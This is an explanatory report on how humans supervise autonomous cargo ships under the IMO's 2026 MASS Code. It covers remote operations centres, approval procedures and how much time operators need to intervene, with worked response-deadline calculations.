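# Human oversight of autonomous ships: delayed intervention and unauthorised control

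## What is an autonomous ship, and who supervises it?

An autonomous ship is a vessel on which software does some of the crew's work, such as keeping a lookout, choosing a course and steering, without a person ordering each action. Hardly any of these ships operate without people. Most still carry a crew, often a reduced one, and a growing number also have operators in a control room ashore. Shipowners want these vessels partly because officers are scarce: Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, cites a 2021 industry estimate of a worldwide shortage of around 89,000 officers by 2026. They also hope for fewer accidents, about 80 per cent of which result from human error, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on Japan's programme. But the people who remain have a harder job in one respect, because an operator ashore may have several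 ships to watch and may need time to understand a situation before acting.

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for international shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships. The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for now. It calls such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), defined as "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction" (IMO, 2026). The preamble narrows the term slightly to ships with autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces work the crew would otherwise do, so more automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. The Code applies to cargo ships, but not to warships or high-speed cargo craft.

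A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, and a remote operator is a qualified person who does so. The autonomous navigation system is the software and equipment that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. Navigation here means planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collision and grounding, and following the route. Software may do one of these jobs while people do the rest. However the jobs are divided, one human master, either aboard or in a ROC, is responsible for the ship at any given time.

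### One voyage, several arrangements

Imagine a container ship of about 130 metres that leaves a busy port, crosses open water and returns. Its concept of operations, the document that describes the ship, its limits and the division of work between people and software, has to settle who does what at each stage. The IMO's model form for this has an entry for every function in every phase of the voyage, with space for who performs it, who supervises it and where they are. For navigation, the imagined ship's plan might look like this:

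| Phase | Who or what perceives | Who or what decides | Who or what acts | Where the people are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the berth | Crew, helped by cameras | Master | Crew at the controls, mechanical mooring arms | On board |
| Fairway, after the crew has left by boat | Remote operator, through radar and camera feeds | Remote operator | Rudder and engine, on orders from shore | In the ROC, with this ship only |
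| Open sea | Autonomous navigation system | Autonomous navigation system | Autonomous navigation system | In the ROC, with several ships |
| Coastal approach on the way back | Autonomous navigation system and remote operator | Autonomous navigation system, under constant watch | Autonomous navigation system | In the ROC, with this ship only |
| Docking, with the crew aboard again | Sensors and crew | Autonomous navigation system, with the master ready to stop it | Autonomous navigation system, mooring arms | On board |

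The plan is invented, but its parts exist. Robot arms already moor the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, according to Kongsberg's *first electric autonomous ship*. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* describes how the Letitia, a 135-metre inland container vessel, undocked, sailed through ordinary port traffic and docked again by itself, while the skipper remained responsible and could intervene at any moment. In a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the Norwegian researcher Rødseth expected this kind of variation, writing that the same ship might be virtually autonomous in deep water and calm weather, and fully under direct remote control in narrow, crowded waters.

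In the fairway, the ship is under remote control. A person ashore studies the pictures, chooses the course and sends the orders, so if the link breaks, nobody is steering. On the open sea, the ship is under supervised autonomy, which means that the software steers and the remote operator supervises. If the link breaks there, the ship loses its supervisor but can keep steering for as long as conditions suit the software. The crew of a passing yacht would see no difference between the two arrangements, since nobody is on the bridge in either case.

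Control can pass from software to a person in two ways. In a handover, the navigation system alerts the remote operator to take control, for example because it cannot find a safe course around a cluster of small fishing boats on the radar. In a takeover, she takes control without an alert, perhaps because she looks at the camera feed and thinks the ship is too close to a tanker. The Code's word "override" covers both, since it refers only to the act of taking control. The operator experiences them quite differently, because a handover may reach her while she is busy with another ship, but before a takeover she has already noticed something about this one.

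Designers set limits in advance that determine how long the software may operate alone. An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a particular system works as intended; for a camera, this might be daylight and clear air. The operational envelope is the set of conditions and limits within which the whole ship, including its people, can operate safely. The IMO suggests including entries such as wind speed, visibility, or a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. Fog can therefore put a camera outside its design domain while radar and an attentive operator keep the ship within its envelope. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it enters a fallback state that its designers have defined beforehand, such as lying at anchor.

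### Four degrees, or none

Much writing about autonomous ships uses a simpler vocabulary of four degrees. The IMO adopted it in 2018 for its regulatory scoping exercise, a review of how existing maritime rules would apply to such ships. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, sets the degrees out as follows:

- Degree One: seafarers are aboard, and automated systems support their decisions.
- Degree Two: people operate the ship from elsewhere, but seafarers are still aboard.
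- Degree Three: people operate the ship from elsewhere, and nobody is aboard.
- Degree Four: the ship's own systems determine its actions.

Morgan also reports that the Code covers all four. That may be fair as a description of the range of ships the Code could admit, but its definitions do not include the degrees. The IMO instead defines a "mode of operation", which covers whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether there are people on board. A ship can have different modes for different functions and can change them during a voyage. Under the four degrees, the imagined container ship would need a new degree every few hours. It leaves the berth at Degree One, passes the fairway at Degree Three and is close to Degree Four at sea. Software docks the ship with a master standing by, which fits none of the four descriptions well.

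Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, object to using a scale at all. They point out that the IMO's degrees combine how much the automation does with where the operators are. In their view, moving a crew ashore changes how much time people need before they can intervene, but does not make the ship more autonomous.

Their more radical claim is that autonomy is either present or absent, and they illustrate it with an ordinary autopilot. On an empty stretch of sea, where the operator knows that nothing can get in the way for some time, the autopilot needs no attention and is autonomous. Among other ships, the same autopilot is merely automatic, because somebody has to keep judging whether it is still safe to use. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, it is autonomous again until the alert sounds.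 The autopilot does the same thing in all three cases, so whether it is autonomous depends on whether a person can safely stop watching.

Rødseth and Wennersberg propose three modes of cooperation instead of levels. In the first, the operator is in control and must be able to act at once. In the second, the automation can steer but needs the operator's continuous attention. In the third, which they call constrained autonomy, the automation is in control but must always be able to alert a human early enough for them to respond. The fairway, the coastal approach and the open sea in the table correspond roughly to these modes.

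They add a fourth, full autonomy, for completeness, but argue that it is unlikely for merchant ships. An owner will want to give a valuable ship new instructions and keep some control over it, and the law will probably still require a captain somewhere. Once an operator is available anyway, it is also usually cheaper to leave the hardest situations to that person than to build software for all of them.

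Rødseth and Wennersberg's objection to a single number for a whole ship seems right, and the Code's wording is closer to theirs than to the four degrees. The IMO calls equipment autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, which is nearly the definition Rødseth and Wennersberg take from ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary for autonomous ships. This approach is also more useful for anyone who has to staff a control room, because "Degree Three" doesn't indicate whether an operator may look after a second ship. A defender of levels could reply that modes ranked by the attention they require from the operator are also a scale, though a short one. Rødseth and Wennersberg come near to granting this when they allow that critics may find nothing fundamentally new in their definitions.

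### What sails in late 2026

Japan has the largest group of autonomous ships in commercial service for which dates are available. They belong to MEGURI2040, a programme that the private Nippon Foundation launched in 2020. According to the Nippon Foundation (2026), the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto passed its government inspection as an autonomous vessel in December 2025, the new container ship Genbu in January 2026, and the Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries trucks and trailers, in March. A fourth ship, the container vessel Mikage, passed on 25 March. Japan inspected the ships under its own rules, before the MASS Code existed. The ferry would fall outside the Code anyway because it carries passengers.

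The programme describes its ships as equivalent to "Level 4", a term from a scale for cars. Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026) explains that the term is a stopgap while the IMO and others debate definitions for ships, and that it means operation without human intervention in particular areas and conditions. Genbu, about 134 metres long, has sailed on that basis between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January 2026.

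A "Level 4" ship can still carry a crew. The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* reports that an experienced crew stays aboard the Olympia Dream Seto and can override the system by hand. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the ferry's operator would make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew knew them better. The date on which a ship enters service as an autonomous vessel is therefore a poor guide to how many hours the software has steered it.

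Two centres on land, one in the city of Nishinomiya and one on a trailer, also monitor the Japanese ships by satellite. On 27 March 2026 the Nishinomiya centre supported Genbu and the ferry at the same time. The Norwegian record contradicts the claim in *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* that nobody else in the world supports several autonomous commercial ships from land at once.

The ship Yara Birkeland carries fertiliser along 11 nautical miles of Norwegian coast, a trip of about an hour. Yara, the company that uses it, dates the ship's first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision to March 2023. By 2024 the crew had shrunk from five to three, and a further cut was planned for when the technician moved ashore. Kongsberg, which supplies the technology, said that people remained on the bridge at all times because the law required it. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel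 Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly, the company that runs the remote operations centre (ROC), won approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and of two vessels per operator that October.

In February 2026 Massterly began a trial with Yara Birkeland and two cargo ships, Marit and Therese, which belong to the Norwegian food wholesaler ASKO. One technician ashore worked with bridge teams aboard the ships, so it appears that mainly the technical post has moved to land so far, while the navigators remain at sea. Marit's builders designed her to cross the Oslofjord with no crew, but Krogness found two people on board pending final approval, able to take control if necessary.

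There is much less evidence about China's container ship Zhi Fei. A photo caption in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits it with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage, but gives neither a date nor the number of people aboard. Among larger ships, Ship & Bunker's *NYK Brings Autonomous Car Carrier to Singapore on Maiden Call* describes the Japanese car carrier Elder Leader as having autonomous capability. The ship sails with a full crew.

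Some vessels operate with nobody aboard, but they are small and do not carry cargo. Reach Remote 1, which is 24 metres long, maps and inspects the seabed under remote control in place of a large offshore ship. According to Krogness, this cuts emissions by 90 per cent and the crew requirement by 75 per cent. Cargo ships need room for freight, so they cannot be made smaller in the same way, and remote control alone would benefit them much less. Their gain has to come from having one crew ashore oversee several ships. In the system that Kongsberg and its research partners are developing, the crew's screens normally show only the most critical information. If a ship is in difficulty, an alert brings up full information about it, and if several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes over some of them.

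## What do the rules require of human oversight?

An owner who wants one crew ashore to look after several ships has to convince a government that the crew could still intervene in time. The MASS Code describes what the owner should show and how the government should check it. Under the Code, operators should have "ample time" to take control, but the Code does not define that phrase.

### How the Code came about

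According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), work on the Code began in 2018, when the IMO's committees for safety, legal affairs and port formalities each started to review the treaties they oversee. The Maritime Safety Committee then drafted the Code. By its 110th session, in 2025, it had finished 18 chapters, and MarineLink reported that mainly the chapter on the human element remained. A working group took up that chapter in the autumn.

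The committee adopted the Code at its 111th session in May 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the Cook Islands thought the draft gave the human element too little consideration. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding the interaction between people and automation, but the committee postponed that subject to the experience-building phase after adoption, when governments and companies are to report how the Code works in practice.

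The chapter on crewing, training and watchkeeping moved from Chapter 15 in the draft to Chapter 14 in the adopted Code, so clause numbers in older commentary may not match. A reference such as II/8.7 means paragraph 8.7 in Part II of the adopted Code.

### Which ships, and what kind of rules

The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, together with their ROCs. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries, other ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service, and high-speed cargo craft. The lower size limit is 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, but the IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. SOLAS chapter I mainly concerns international voyages, so a ship that stays on one country's coast, such as Yara Birkeland or Genbu, is subject mainly to that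 country's own rules.

Even for an eligible ship, the Code applies only where the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, finds the other rules impracticable or insufficient. It can apply to a single function, so a fully crewed ship with one autonomous system may come under it. IMO (2026) states that autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS and other mandatory conventions. Where a ship meets a SOLAS requirement in a different way under the Code, its SOLAS certificates should show the exemption or equivalent arrangement.

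Part III of the Code uses what the IMO calls a goal-based method. Each chapter sets a goal and lists the functional requirements a ship must meet to reach it. Many of these requirements come with "expected performances", against which an inspector can check a design. The goal of the navigation chapter, for example, is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that a person can override the navigation system, and the expected performance is that the means of doing so is simple, independent and immediate. The designer can choose the mechanism, such as a button or a lever.

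The main clauses on human oversight are in Part II, which always applies, whereas a flag state can agree to waive chapters of Part III that do not suit a particular ship. The oversight clauses are as broad as any goal in Part III and have no expected performances, although the committee's report describes Parts I and II as prescriptive. An inspector therefore has less guidance for judging whether an operator can supervise a ship than for judging the operator's override button.

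### How a ship and its control room gain approval

The company seeking approval, which the Code calls the submitter, begins with the concept of operations, the document on which every step of the assessment is based. It should describe how people on board and in the ROC control the ship, monitor it and intervene. For the imagined container ship, the submitter would have to explain why an operator can watch several ships on the open sea but has to give this one her full attention in the fairway.

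Approval has five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The submitter drafts the concept of operations, a high-level risk assessment and the "approval basis", which sets out what the project will have to demonstrate.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The submitter assesses the risks of every autonomous or remote function. It also summarises which tasks people and software perform in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the flag state to evaluate the operators' workload.
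3. **Testing.** The submitter carries out the agreed tests. Simulation can provide some of the evidence but should not replace full-scale trials.
4. **Final approval.** The submitter shows that the evidence satisfies the approval basis and proposes inspections for the ship's working life.
5. **Operation.** The ship sails under the agreed conditions, and later changes may send parts of the project back for assessment.

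The standard throughout is the safety expected of a conventional ship. A ship can start sailing during the testing step on provisional certificates, which restrict it to a particular area and period. Remote operators should take part in the validation, in realistic scenarios, and the test plan should consider unexpected inputs and their timing. A flag state could use these provisions to measure how quickly operators respond, for example by having the software request a handover while an operator is busy with another ship and timing how long she takes to understand the situation and act. The Code permits such a test but does not specifically call for it.

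A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate. The attached record includes the concept of operations, the division of tasks, the authorised deviations from other rules and a list of approved ROCs. Each ROC needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The ROC's record should list any operational restrictions and describe the quality of the connection.

The flag state issues these certificates or leaves this to an organisation it recognises, typically a classification society, which is a company that checks ships against technical standards. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by one such society, says that certifying a ROC is a matter for the flag states of its ships. A control room in Norway that operates a Norwegian, a British and a Japanese ship would therefore need a certificate from each of the three governments, which could assess the same operator differently.

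Each ship also needs a document stating its minimum safe crew, including any remote operators. The remote operations centre (ROC) needs such a document for each ship it operates. A ROC with several ships should draw up a master plan for watchkeeping, for approval by every flag state concerned. This plan is a useful safeguard because it should show whether two flag states are relying on the same person at the same time.

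### What happens when the owner adds a ship

The Code does not limit the number of ships per operator. Under II/6.4.2, the submitter should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if a change in the assumptions behind an approval, or in the systems and equipment, alters the concept of operations. For example, the IMO says that if a ROC is approved to control one ship and the owner adds a second, "it may be necessary to review the approval assumptions".

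Adding a ship does not automatically cancel the approval, and the flag state may decide how much work the submitter has to repeat. It might ask for little if the new ship comes with its own operator and desk. It has good reason to ask for more if the same operator will watch both ships, because she may be busy with the new ship when the first ship requires intervention. Massterly's approvals in Norway grew this way, from one vessel per operator to two.

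The submitter should re-evaluate the concept of operations after changes to hardware, software, operations or management. A software update can leave an operator with less time for each alert even if her fleet stays the same size, which makes the problem less visible. For example, an update that makes the navigation system more cautious might double the number of alerts.

### The oversight clauses

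Five paragraphs contain most of what the Code asks of oversight. Four of them refer to time or readiness, each in different words:

| Paragraph | Subject | Standard for time or readiness |
|---|---|---|
| II/8.7.1 | What operators should be able to do | None |
| II/8.7.2 | Readiness to take over | "always be able and prepared" |
| II/8.7.4 | Conditions for taking responsibility | "ample time and sufficient information" |
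| II/10.7 | Design of the software | A time frame that minimises risk and disruption |
| III/16.5 | Means of override | "immediately" |

Under II/8.7.1, crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise the system and intervene. They should also be able to verify the system's decisions "as appropriate" and override them "if required". These qualifications mean that an operator doesn't have to approve every change of course in advance. If the software turns the ship ten degrees to avoid a ferry, the operator only needs to be able to see why and reverse the decision.

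The Code is stricter about the voyage plan, which the navigation system should not be able to use or modify until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct (III/16.4.1.1). The software may steer around the ferry within agreed limits, but it needs a human decision before it takes a different route to port.

II/8.7.2 is the most demanding of the five. The people responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task, because a ship without any human interaction has limitations. Taken literally, this would rule out much supervised autonomy. An operator dealing with an engine fire on one ship is not prepared to take over another, and nobody ashore is able to take over a ship whose communications link has failed.

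Other parts of the Code provide for desks that serve several ships (the chapter on alerts) and for fallback states after a loss of connection (III/17.2.9). A more workable reading is that operators must be able to take over within the time the ship can give them, which is close to Rødseth and Wennersberg's constrained autonomy. Still, a cautious flag state could rely on the literal wording and insist on one operator for each ship.

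The phrase "ample time" comes from II/8.7.4, which says that operators should have enough time and information to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. The IMO defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the ship's systems, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. For the operator whose ship has met a cluster of fishing boats, this means finding the boats on the radar, working out which are moving, and judging where they will be in a few minutes. She needs time to do all of this before she can sensibly choose a course, as well as the second or two it takes to press the override button.

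II/8.7.4 doesn't state who should provide the time. In practice this is largely up to the designers and the company, since an operator can't create more time once an alert has sounded. They can make the system alert her earlier, slow the ship down in difficult waters, or give her fewer ships to watch.

II/10.7 addresses the same problem through the ship's software, which should let people take control or adjust its behaviour "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations". Suppose an operator needs four minutes to understand a situation, but her ship will be dangerously close to another in three. Taking the full four minutes would put the ship in danger, but acting sooner could mean choosing a course before she understands the traffic. Only an earlier alert or a slower ship can satisfy both II/8.7.4 and II/10.7.

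The software should also show the status of its tasks at any time and confirm the operator's actions where necessary. This matters more ashore than on a bridge, where an officer can see and feel the ship turn. An operator who has ordered a turn and sees no result needs to know whether the order failed to arrive or the ship is slow to respond.

III/16.5 covers the override, which should be available wherever people can control navigation. It should be simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides, and able to give control "immediately". Independence matters because a frozen navigation computer could otherwise block the override. However, "immediately" refers only to how fast the equipment transfers control, and the person taking over may have only just looked up from another screen.

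A remote operator's equipment may respond with a slight delay, because her commands and the pictures she bases them on travel over a radio or satellite link. III/17.2.3 lists latency, the delay in transmission, among the factors that determine whether a connection is adequate, but sets no maximum. The operator also needs to know who is in control. Under III/18.2.5, two places cannot control the ship at the same time, and displays on the ship and in the ROC should clearly indicate which one is in control.

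### Should the Code set a number of seconds?

The Code does not set a human response time in seconds or minutes. The IMO does set such times for equipment. At the same session in May, the committee adopted a standard for a radio system that exchanges data between ships, under which the equipment should be ready within two minutes of being switched on. Under the Code itself, ships should keep their data logs for at least 30 days. The drafters could have included a figure for people too, and there are reasonable arguments for and against doing so.

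The best argument for leaving the response time open is that the right limit depends on the ship and its surroundings. Five minutes might be plenty for a ship alone on the open sea but far too long for the same ship in a fairway. A single limit would either make owners keep an operator on constant standby in empty ocean or permit dangerous delays near the coast. It could also discourage better designs, such as systems that detect trouble earlier and so give the operator more time to respond.

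The drafters also had little experience to guide them. During the debate in May, one delegation argued that nobody yet knew enough about how ROCs perform to decide whether one could count as part of a ship's bridge. Delegations also warned against unintended barriers where technology and operational experience are still developing. A response-time limit set with so little experience would have been partly a guess, and once it was in the Code, owners might have treated it as proof that any faster response was safe.

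An open standard, however, leaves the decision to flag states, and some are less equipped than others to make it. Delegations noted that many developing countries have limited technical expertise and lack some of the institutions needed to oversee autonomous ships. Their governments may have to accept the submitter's claim that the time is ample. Two governments could also reach different conclusions about identical ships, which would give owners a reason to register with the more lenient one.

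The lack of a figure also causes trouble after an accident. If an operator took control 90 seconds after an alert and the ship still ran aground, the company could argue that she was slow, and she could argue that the alert came too late. If nobody had agreed beforehand how much time she should have, an investigator would have to decide in hindsight how much was ample.

Meeting these objections does not require one number for every ship. A flag state could ask each submitter to state, for each phase of the voyage, the longest time its operators need to intervene and the shortest warning the ship will give them, and to demonstrate both in tests. For the container ship, the two figures might differ considerably between the fairway and the open sea.

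The Code's forms would need only a small addition. The ROC's record already has space for network latency and a table for operational limitations, whose examples include the human element and the number of control stations. But it has no dedicated entry for how long an operator may take to respond, although this can easily be the longest delay in the chain. Requiring a response-time figure for each ship seems better than a universal limit or the present wording, because the standard could vary with the circumstances and inspectors would still have something to measure.

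### National rules and classification societies

While the Code is voluntary, an owner's binding duties come mainly from national law and the existing conventions. Norway is the most concrete example of how a government can limit supervision. Massterly's two-vessel limit concerns workload rather than response time. The law has also kept people on Yara Birkeland's bridge.

Whether remote operators can eventually replace those people depends partly on how each government treats a ROC. The STCW Convention of 1978 sets international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping. II/14.1.3 of the Code states that a flag state may regard a ROC as a location directly associated with the bridge, so that the Convention's watchkeeping rules can also apply to remote operators. The delegation that thought experience was too limited wanted to leave this question to the experience-building phase,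 but the working group kept the paragraph. The word "may" lets each flag state decide whether an officer in a control room can keep the bridge watch or whether an officer must be aboard.

Japan inspected its four ships under its own rules. It has also proposed that the IMO collect feedback on a standard form, in three categories, to help governments learn from such ships. South Korea suggested a three-stage process modelled on an earlier one for the treaty on ships' ballast water. China drafted the certificate forms that the working group used as its starting point. These contributions to the international process do not show what the Chinese or South Korean authorities require of an operator at home.

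In the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international maritime autonomous surface ships* (2026), the British government is still asking the maritime sector for contributions and promises further guidance on the voluntary Code. The U.S. Coast Guard announced the Code in August but did not add a response time or a supervision duty. The announcement is a blog post and does not replace formal regulations, so it cannot establish what American law requires of operators.

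Classification societies will do much of the practical checking where flag states delegate it to them. DNV emphasises that the master may be ashore but must be able to intervene. Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, another classification society, writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention is shifting from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation. If he is right, the societies will need to become as good at assessing control rooms and their staff as they are at assessing machinery.

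An owner may also have to meet the requirements of the countries the ship visits. At the May session, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. A ship whose flag state accepts one operator for three vessels might therefore need its own operator when it approaches another country's port.

### When the rules become binding

The Maritime Safety Committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). A working group is to design the experience-building phase at that meeting because it ran out of time in May. It will decide which data to collect, draw up a reporting template and specify a shared database. Until then, governments have a voluntary Code but no agreed way to report how it performs.

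The IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, drawing on this experience, and to adopt it by 1 July 2030. It would enter into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. In May, several delegations called the schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the date, which the committee may revisit. DNV adds that the IMO does not have to complete the experience-building phase before it adopts the code, so it could adopt binding rules without all the evidence from that phase.

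Shipping Australia's *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code* argues that the phase should be a stress test of the Code in real operation, not a passive reporting exercise. For human oversight, much will depend on the template. If companies report only accidents and equipment failures, the drafters will know little more about "ample time" in 2028 than they did in 2026. They would learn much more if companies recorded every request for human help, how long the operator took to respond, and how long the ship could safely have waited.

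## How long can a ship safely wait for a human?

A ship can wait for as long as nothing in its surroundings or machinery calls for human action. An operator can therefore safely look away only if she can be ready in less time than that. Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF have turned this idea into a comparison of two times. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, define the maximum response time, or TMR, as the interval from the automation's warning until the operator is "able to give the correct response". The response deadline, or TDL, is the shortest time that could pass between the moment the automation detects a potential problem and the moment it has to start a fallback. The delay is acceptable if

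TDL > TMR

Rødseth and Wennersberg call this a necessary criterion for the safe use of autonomy and add that it must hold under the prevailing conditions. A ship can therefore meet it in clear weather and fail it an hour later in fog, even if nothing has changed in the control room.

Both times are worst cases, so an operator who usually responds in 40 seconds but occasionally needs three minutes has a TMR of three minutes.

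TDL and TMR also start at different moments. TDL starts when the software detects a problem, and TMR starts when it warns the operator. If the software spends 30 seconds checking whether a radar echo is really a boat before it warns her, a designer has to subtract those 30 seconds from TDL before comparing it with TMR. TMR stops when the operator can respond, but her order still has to reach the ship and the ship still has to turn, so the designer has to subtract that time too.

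Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that a handover within the operational envelope, as ISO/TS 23860 describes it, is part of normal operation. But a late response can turn such a handover into a fallback.

### Calculating the deadline

Fjørtoft and Rødseth propose to calculate TDL from a map of everything that the designers expect to happen to the ship. The map has one region for situations that the automation can handle alone and another for those that need the operator. The designers trace every route from the present situation to a fallback, add up the shortest time each step could take, and use the lowest total:

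TDL = the minimum, over all routes, of the sum of the step times

For example, a container ship on the open sea might face two possible dangers. A vessel ahead would become urgent in eight minutes, while a steering fault close to that vessel would become urgent in three. The ship can therefore safely wait at most three minutes for a human, even if the steering fault is much less likely.

The calculation isn't possible in a third region, where the automation may or may not find a safe solution. When the ship meets a cluster of fishing boats, for example, nobody can know beforehand how long the software will search for a course, or whether it will find one. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest that designers limit the search to, say, 20 seconds, after which the software must alert the operator. Alternatively, designers can assign the situation from the start to the operator, who then has to supervise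 while the software tries. Once they have done one or the other for every uncertain situation, each situation left to the software alone has a known deadline, as constrained autonomy requires.

### Can the operator rely on an early warning?

Under constrained autonomy, an operator may turn to another ship or leave her desk, because the automation will alert her at least one TMR before she has to act. The alert must therefore come before the automation reaches its limits. If a camera needs two miles of visibility, an alert at two miles leaves the operator no time to respond. The alert might have to come at three miles, depending on how fast fog can thicken. Rødseth and Wennersberg call the smaller range of conditions in which there is still time for a warning the "constrained autonomy domain".

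The adopted text of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* is somewhat less demanding. Under II/8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect only whether its current state meets its operational design domain. The chapter on alerts comes closer, with examples that include an alert when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" that domain. Only an "about to exceed" alert gives the operator any time beforehand, and the Code does not specify how much.

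The software cannot give an early warning if it fails to detect that it needs help. A small wooden boat, for example, may return too weak an echo for the radar to register. The software then sounds no alert and the deadline for intervening passes unnoticed, so it makes no difference how quickly the operator could have responded. An operator watching the camera feed might have spotted the boat, but constrained autonomy allowed her to look elsewhere.

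Rødseth wrote in his 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's proceedings that it was not yet clear how easily designers could identify the necessary limits. Deep learning, which trains software on examples, makes it impossible to define in advance where the software's abilities end. He expected constrained autonomy to help operators keep their grasp of a situation, but noted that he and his team had not studied whether it did.

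He proposes setting limits on things that are easy to measure, such as the weather, the number of other ships and their distance. For example, a rule that the operator must be called whenever more than five ships are within six miles works even if the software cannot tell which of them is dangerous. Such a rule covers many situations that the designers did not foresee, but the count still leaves out the wooden boat.

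The German project B ZERO tried to set such limits for a ship that could go without a bridge watch for eight hours while the crew remained aboard. In *Learning to Swim*, Ugé and Hochgeschurz list 15 factors, with limits the project chose through two workshops and a questionnaire for six partners. An officer must take over in wind of force 8 or more, and must come and assess the situation if visibility is three nautical miles or less. An officer must also come if the radar loses a target within 12 miles and the other ship's identification signal is missing too. This last rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover objects that were never detected. The limit for traffic density, which matters a great deal for collisions, was still "to be defined".

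A test of constrained autonomy should therefore measure missed alerts as well as response times. Testers could put small boats, floating containers and unlit craft in the ship's path and record how often the software alerts the operator, and at what distance. If it misses too many of these hazards, the operator has to keep watching regardless of the calculated deadline.

### Where the time goes

Between the first sign of trouble and a change in the ship's course there are at least eight delays:

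| Delay | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | Rain, waves, small targets, repeated checks before the alert |
| Sending the alert and pictures | A slow or crowded link |
| Noticing the alert | Other alerts, noise, work on another ship |
| Reaching the control station | Distance, sleep |
| Understanding the situation | Heavy traffic, missing or badly arranged information |
| Deciding what to do | Several possible courses, uncertainty about the other ship |
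| Sending the command | The same link, in the other direction |
| Turning or stopping the ship | Size, load, speed, wind and current |

Detection and the ship's own movement reduce the time available for a human to respond. Most of the response time is spent noticing the alert, reaching the controls, understanding the situation and deciding what to do. It doesn't much matter whether a company subtracts the communication delay from the available time or adds it to the response time, as long as it counts the delay in each direction once.

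Designers can shorten several of these delays without making people work faster. Fjørtoft and Rødseth describe a display that gives each ship a single overall status, equal to the worst value among its main functions. The ship sends detailed data only about whatever is abnormal, so the operator can start with the faulty system. The Code's chapter on alerts also says that each situation should trigger no more than one alert, where practicable, and that audible alerts should guide people to the right station. These measures save time only on problems that the software has classified as abnormal.

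Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest maximum human response times, meant only as indicative values, based on experience with conventional ships. An operator already overseeing the ship might need up to 10 seconds. Someone at the controls but busy with other work, or a remote operator called away from other tasks, might need up to two minutes. A person elsewhere and possibly asleep might need up to ten minutes. Rødseth and Wennersberg later considered it very likely that a remote operator would respond in less than a minute, but used 20 minutes as an example for a sleeping crew. The two papers' figures differ by a factor of about two in both cases, and experiments with real operators are a better guide than either.

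All these values assume that the operator is free to respond. If an alert from one ship occupies her for five minutes and a second ship sounds an alert one minute after the first, the second ship has to wait four minutes before she looks at it. If she then needs two minutes to get ready, her response time for that ship is six minutes instead of two. Under the Code, a station showing alerts for several ships should be able to delegate them to another station, but this helps only if the other station is staffed.

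### Eight minutes at sea, 108 seconds in harbour

The time available in a simple encounter depends on how far away the other vessel is when the ship detects it, how far away it is when the ship has to act, and how fast the two approach each other.

Time available = (detection distance − action distance) ÷ closing speed

At sea, two ships might approach each other at a combined 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute. If they detect each other at six miles, they have 12 minutes before they meet. If the ship must act by two miles, when four minutes remain, a human has eight minutes to respond.

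In harbour, a small boat might approach at a combined speed of 10 knots. The ship detects it at half a mile, three minutes away. The ship has to act by 0.2 miles, when 72 seconds remain, so it can wait 108 seconds for a human.

These figures are illustrative. They assume that both vessels keep their course and speed, and that the ship can turn or stop within the chosen action distance. For the 130-metre container ship, 0.2 miles is less than three times its length, so trials would have to show whether that is enough at harbour speed.

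Changing the detection distance and the speed gives very different results:

| Setting | Detection distance | Slower approach | Base case speed | Faster approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, action at 2 miles | 12 miles | 30 min at 20 knots | 20 min at 30 knots | 15 min at 40 knots |
| Sea, action at 2 miles | 6 miles | 12 min | 8 min | 6 min |
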